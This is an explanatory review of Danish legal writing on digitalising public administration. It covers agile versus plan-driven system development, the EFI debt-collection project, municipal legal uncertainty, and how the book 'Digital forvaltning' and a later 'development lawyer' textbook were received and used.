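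Danish law fits the plan-driven approach better, mainly because it limits how far authorities can delegate public power to private companies. Hansen draws on two Ombudsman cases from 2008 and 2013, in which law firms had communicated with a citizen or drafted rulings for an authority. The authority needed a proper reason for using a private firm and had to choose one with the right expertise and no conflict of interest. It also had to set clear guidelines on who did what and take real responsibility for the outcome. According to Hansen, the guidelines must be ready by the time the parties sign their agreement.

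An authority can meet these conditions fairly easily if its lawyers write a complete legal specification and the supplier only turns it into code. In agile work, the team specifies and programs at the same time, which makes it harder to keep the legal choices with the authority. Hansen concludes that authorities can't lawfully use a purely agile approach, but can combine agile work with a legal specification written in advance.

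A complete plan may be wrong, and the customer may not find out until the supplier delivers the system. Hansen cites a 2001 study of more than 200 software projects, in which the finished systems contained slightly less than half of the original specification because the requirements had changed along the way. She also cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who found that changes become much more expensive late in a project. His finding supports dealing with the law early, but it also means that a legal mistake in the original plan can be very expensive to fix.

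EFI was an ambitious system to plan in advance, since it was meant to collect debts owed to about 800 public bodies under rules ranging from the Danish Code of 1683 to a 2005 statute. The software would score each debtor and place people with similar scores on the same "track", a planned series of steps such as reminders and deductions from wages. A case officer could take someone off the track and make an individual plan, but the tender documents treated this as a break with the idea behind the system.

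The contract gave little opportunity to learn during the project. The tax administration set the main timetable and divided the work into phases, but would take over the whole system only at the end. To change anything, the supplier had to submit a proposal covering at least 19 points. The tax administration would take part mostly at the beginning and the end, through a project unit that Hansen thinks was probably far removed from the staff who knew debt collection. She argues that delivering working parts regularly, and testing them against the law as well as the specification, would have reduced the risk.

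Hansen's evidence is limited because her study is a master's thesis and the tender documents show only how the tax administration intended to run the project. She also wrongly writes that EFI never went into operation. Andersen and Røhl mention a 2015 legal review of parts of EFI that were then supporting automatic debt collection.

EFI is also weak evidence against early legal work. The project had a detailed plan, but the Ombudsman criticised the ministry for not documenting, as the work went on, how it had built administrative law into the system. The case shows that a detailed specification doesn't guarantee a lawful system, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened if lawyers had mapped the rules properly at the start.

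The best reply to the objection is that an authority can map the law more than once. Hansen herself writes that building a system can raise new legal questions and that the legal specification should grow during agile work. For day care, a team might start with the application form, and a lawyer would check how it handles incomplete applications and representatives before the team moves on to the discount. Andersen and Røhl note that a new Ombudsman opinion can require an authority to reconsider the legal assessments behind a system already in use.

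The authority would still need an overall map at the start, or the team could keep postponing an awkward legal requirement. That happened with the rental-income system, whose developers left representation out of the first version. Repeated mapping also takes lawyers' time throughout the project, and Hansen doesn't estimate how much.

She even suggests that it probably matters little whether the documentation comes before, during or after development, as long as the team tests working parts often. This seems too relaxed, given the trouble poor documentation had already caused the tax administration. An authority that writes everything down afterwards will also find it hard to prove that it made the legal choices itself.

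### Legal uncertainty in municipal projects

More recent evidence comes from VIVE, Denmark's national research centre for welfare. For *Kommuner i digital forandring*, Ballegaard, Bjørnholt and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies of digital change in local government and interviewed six municipal experts, four researchers and 13 citizens who had trouble with digital services. They report that legal grey areas and a lack of standardisation can create uncertainty when municipalities introduce new technology, and that a national strategy with uniform rules and guidance could make the process easier.

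This fits the earlier interviews, in which practice varied most where legal sources were sparse. It also points to a weakness in leaving all the legal work to each authority. Municipalities that separately map the same day-care rules may well reach different answers, and a small municipality may not have a lawyer available for the work. National guidance would let them share part of it, although each would still have to check its own system.

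The review is too broad to show whether Danish municipalities have become more or less certain about the law since the book appeared. It covers studies from 2014 to 2024, some of them from other countries, and includes technology such as video calls as well as casework systems. Its clearest support for repeated mapping is the finding that the consequences of digital change are hard to predict, so Ballegaard and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation.

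The interviews with citizens in the autumn of 2024 suggest that problems with representation and guidance persisted. People got help from relatives, library staff, volunteers and neighbours, and gave little weight to data security when choosing whom to ask. The researchers warn that some of this help may create legal and security problems for both the citizen and the helper. Some interviewees had missed important meetings or been fined because they could not manage digital contact with the authorities. The 13 interviewees were chosen because they had difficulties, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

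## How the book has been received and used

Of the studies of Danish authorities, two cite *Digital forvaltning* (Andersen and Røhl's interview study and Hansen's master's thesis), but none set out to test it. The Ombudsman also quoted page 81 of the book in his 2022 report on the rental-income system. These are the only confirmed uses of the book by people other than its authors. Web searches find no published review, although they could easily miss one in a subscription law journal. Most of the evidence about the book's reception therefore comes from footnotes, which rarely show what a writer thought of the book as a whole.

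### What others cite it for

The three works refer to seven specific pages.

| Page | What the citation supports | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Early digital tools left manual casework much as it was | Hansen |
| 42 | Legal writers divide system development into phases | Hansen |
| 81 | Authorities must design and use technology to support lawful administration | The Ombudsman |
| 95 | The basis for deciding to digitalise (further reading only) | Hansen |
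| 104 | New systems automate legal assessments, so the legal limits on development need clarifying | Hansen |
| 106 | An authority needs a proper reason to use a private developer, and the team needs technical and project-management skills | Hansen |
| 199 | Authorities should tell people about important steps in a case and explain them | Andersen and Røhl |

Andersen and Røhl include the book in a list of general works, which shows that they thought it relevant, but they don't assess it. Their citation of page 199 matters more because it supports a statement about what good administration requires. They also cite an older commentary by Niels Fenger, an administrative law scholar, for the same point.

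Andersen and Røhl cite Motzfeldt's 2020 textbook at least three times in the same article. They use it to discuss the risk of unclear law in fast-changing fields, the National Social Appeals Board's criticism of automated letters, and the duty to keep systems lawful at all times. By 2021, they were already drawing on the newer book at least as much as on the 2019 one.

Hansen cites the 2019 book in at least seven footnotes, mostly for background. She cites page 42 as one example of how legal writers split development into phases, and seems to conclude that these writers take a plan-driven project for granted. She favours a more agile approach, so this is the closest any known citation comes to criticising the book. But she is commenting on the legal literature in general and does not dispute page 42 specifically.

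She relies more on older works for her main question, which is whether an authority that hires a software company is handing over public power. She cites Abkenar's own 2017 book, *Delegation af myndighedsudøvelse til private aktører*, more than a dozen times. It distinguishes two approaches to letting private firms prepare cases. Under the traditional one, an authority could use a firm without a statute only if the firm's work obviously had no influence on the outcome. Later Ombudsman opinions, including the two on law firms, allow more.

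Hansen disagrees most clearly with Motzfeldt's 2016 article on delegation. Motzfeldt saw the legal risk in turning rules into code, because that step fixes how the rules will apply. Hansen replies that if the programmers follow a complete specification, the specification has already fixed how the rules apply. If it covers whether step-siblings count towards the day-care discount, for example, the programmer has no legal question left to decide, and the authority needs to have written that part itself. Both positions lead to much the same advice, since Motzfeldt worried that programmers often don't get a specification that thorough.

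### Works that don't show its influence

Røhl returned to the subject on his own in *Styring af myndigheders teknologianvendelse* (2023), an essay on how society should govern automated casework. He did not cite the book again, or anything else by Motzfeldt. This is a little surprising, because one of his main arguments concerns the same question as page 81 of the book. He writes that Danish legislation and the Ombudsman's practice deal overwhelmingly with a single decision by a single official, and contain little about how authorities should set up their systems. Motzfeldt and Abkenar thought the Ombudsman's practice already supported a duty to design systems for lawful administration.

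He may have disagreed with them, thought the duty too general to be of much use, or not needed the reference in a short essay. His proposals fit the second explanation best. He wants an expert committee to consider new legislation and guidance, more expertise among public managers, and stronger supervisory bodies. By his count, parliament had adapted the Public Administration Act to digital technology in only two respects in 25 years.

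Næser's *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), a 349-page revision of a doctoral thesis, examines how the wish to automate affects the content of statutes, especially when lawmakers remove individual discretion so that a computer can apply the rule. The catalogue summary of the thesis mentions no earlier literature, so it doesn't show whether Næser used *Digital forvaltning* (2019).

Motzfeldt also wrote *ForvaltIT*, so any citations of the book there would be little evidence of its reception. For the norm that authorities must have sound workflows, she cites two general handbooks on administrative law rather than the book.

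### Use by authorities and law firms

The Ombudsman's single quotation from the book is the strongest sign of official use, despite its circularity, because the Ombudsman used it in a report to tell an authority what it should have done.

None of the works that cite the book mentions an authority that used it to plan a system or a law firm that relied on it. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a project lawyer who takes a checklist from a textbook has little reason to say so publicly.

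Authorities that map the law before building a system may have reasons other than the book for doing so. The Ombudsman asked for such mapping in 2014, five years before the book came out. Hansen notes, citing official guidance, that the public sector's shared requirements for digital solutions also oblige project teams to take account of administrative law before development begins.

Data protection law can lead to similar work. Røhl describes a 2022 decision in which Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, criticised how the Capital Region tested changes to its large health-record system. Datatilsynet said the region should have considered beforehand how the changes would affect every IT system connected to the health-record system. A region that now maps those connections is doing much the same as what the Ombudsman asked for in the rental case, but not necessarily because of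 him or the book.

### The development lawyer

Motzfeldt's next textbook on the subject, *Fra forvaltningsjurist til udviklingsjurist* ("From administrative lawyer to development lawyer", 2020), appeared a year after *Digital forvaltning*. She wrote it with Jøren Ullits, who teaches administrative law at the University of Southern Denmark, and Jens Kjellerup, a programmer and consultant in Ballerup municipality. The lawyer Emilie Loiborg joined them for the second edition, published in February 2024. Its title, *Fra forvaltningsjurist til udviklings- og driftsjurist*, adds the "operations lawyer", who works with a system once it is in use.

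Lawyers in public administration have traditionally handled individual cases or judged whether somebody else handled them correctly. A development lawyer joins while a casework system is still being planned and works out what the law requires of it. The textbook calls this taking a "first-instance perspective", which means asking how the authority should carry out the law, and not only whether a court or appeals board would later accept the result.

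The four authors explained the role in an interview with the magazine of Horten, the law firm where Loiborg works. Motzfeldt said that these lawyers must take responsibility for making the system lawful, since nobody can blame a data analyst or project manager for not knowing which legal assessments it needs. Loiborg added that a lawyer who arrives late easily becomes the person who has to say no. If the lawyer is there from the start, the team can often adjust the plan to make the system lawful.

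Much of the lawyer's job is communication. Loiborg said the long memos lawyers usually write are not always suitable, and that authorities need to organise projects so that the lawyer's advice gets through. Ullits said the advice should follow the project as it changes and suit its agile way of working. Their comments address the concern Hansen raised about legal writing on system development, although nothing indicates that her thesis prompted them.

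In the interview, the authors discuss their own book in the magazine of a firm that employs one of them, so it isn't independent evidence of how the book was received. Motzfeldt's most encouraging claim is that project teams understood the legal requirements and even "embraced" them once she discussed concrete cases, but this is her impression of projects she visited while working on the book.

She also rejected the common complaint that regulation lags behind technology. She thinks regulation is growing in places where Danish lawyers are not used to looking, such as technical standards, EU guidance and decisions by foreign data protection authorities. But Røhl thinks existing Danish and EU law is not enough to govern automated casework. They could both be partly right, because an authority can have many scattered rules to follow and still be unsure how to set up a particular system.

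### From design to operation

The second edition roughly follows a project from its first legal questions to the running system. After chapters on the lawyer's role, the technology and the sources of law, it deals with how an authority starts a project and which tasks it may leave to others. Four later chapters cover most of the practical work of the development and operations lawyer.

The chapter on design opens with administrative law by design and then covers the use of data, the management of cases, people's rights, accessibility and security. It has separate sections on guidance, representation, hearing the citizen and giving reasons. A team building a day-care system can consult these sections to decide whether a parent's brother can apply on her behalf and what the decision letter must explain.

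The next chapter is about automation, which the authors call "transformation". The lawyer collects and sorts the legal sources, identifies the information that each rule needs, and interprets the rule precisely enough for a programmer to use. For the sibling discount, the lawyer would have to decide who counts as a sibling, on what date, and which register holds this information. The authors also consider how far technical conditions may affect the interpretation.

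The book gives discretion its own chapter because it is harder to automate. When a statute requires an individual assessment, Danish law generally forbids authorities from replacing it with a fixed rule. Suppose a municipality must assess individually whether a child's special needs justify priority for a place. A system that rejected every child below a certain score would probably break this principle, even if the score was a sensible guide in most cases. The chapter also covers equal treatment, proportionality, legitimate expectations and the requirement to decide on relevant grounds.

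The second edition's final chapter covers launch and operation, including testing, preparing staff, and supervising both the authority's own work and its suppliers. The 2020 edition had already touched on this subject, since Andersen and Røhl cited it on keeping systems lawful.

*Digital forvaltning* also discusses data ethics. Loiborg justified this in the interview by saying that a project can be lawful and still be a bad idea, for instance because of its carbon emissions or its effect on trust in the authority.

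### Teaching

No known source names a course that assigned *Digital forvaltning*. Hansen used it in her thesis as a student, but she may have found it herself. University reading lists from 2019 and 2020 would be the best place to check.

There is slightly more evidence about the later book. Its publisher classes it as a textbook, and Motzfeldt, Ullits and Loiborg all have university posts. In the Horten interview, Ullits said that students at the University of Southern Denmark learn to explain legal abstractions to other professions and to turn those professions' technical language into legal questions. It would be natural for him to use his own book, but he didn't say which one the students read.

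Demand for either book in ordinary degree courses may have been modest. Røhl wrote in 2023 that law, political science and economics degrees were behind in teaching future public managers about the issues technology raises. He thought shorter professional programmes, such as those for social workers, had done more.

### Whether the later book replaces the earlier one

No source shows that the later textbook builds on *Digital forvaltning* or replaces it. The 2024 edition is formally a new edition of the 2020 book, and the authors did not mention the 2019 book in the interview. Motzfeldt is the only author the 2019 book and the later textbook share.

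The 2019 book and the 2024 edition clearly overlap in subject. Early computing, the decision to digitalise, private developers, administrative law by design and the giving of reasons all come up on the pages that others cite from the 2019 book, and each has its own section in the 2024 edition. Motzfeldt therefore probably reused some of her earlier thinking, but similar headings don't show how much of the text or argument she carried over.

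The 2024 edition is a better choice for current law than the 2019 book, which came out before the Ombudsman's 2022 report on connected systems. The newer edition has a section on dividing responsibility between such systems and covers NIS2, a newer EU directive on cybersecurity. But it describes the EU's AI Act as a proposal, because the EU did not adopt the Act until later in 2024.
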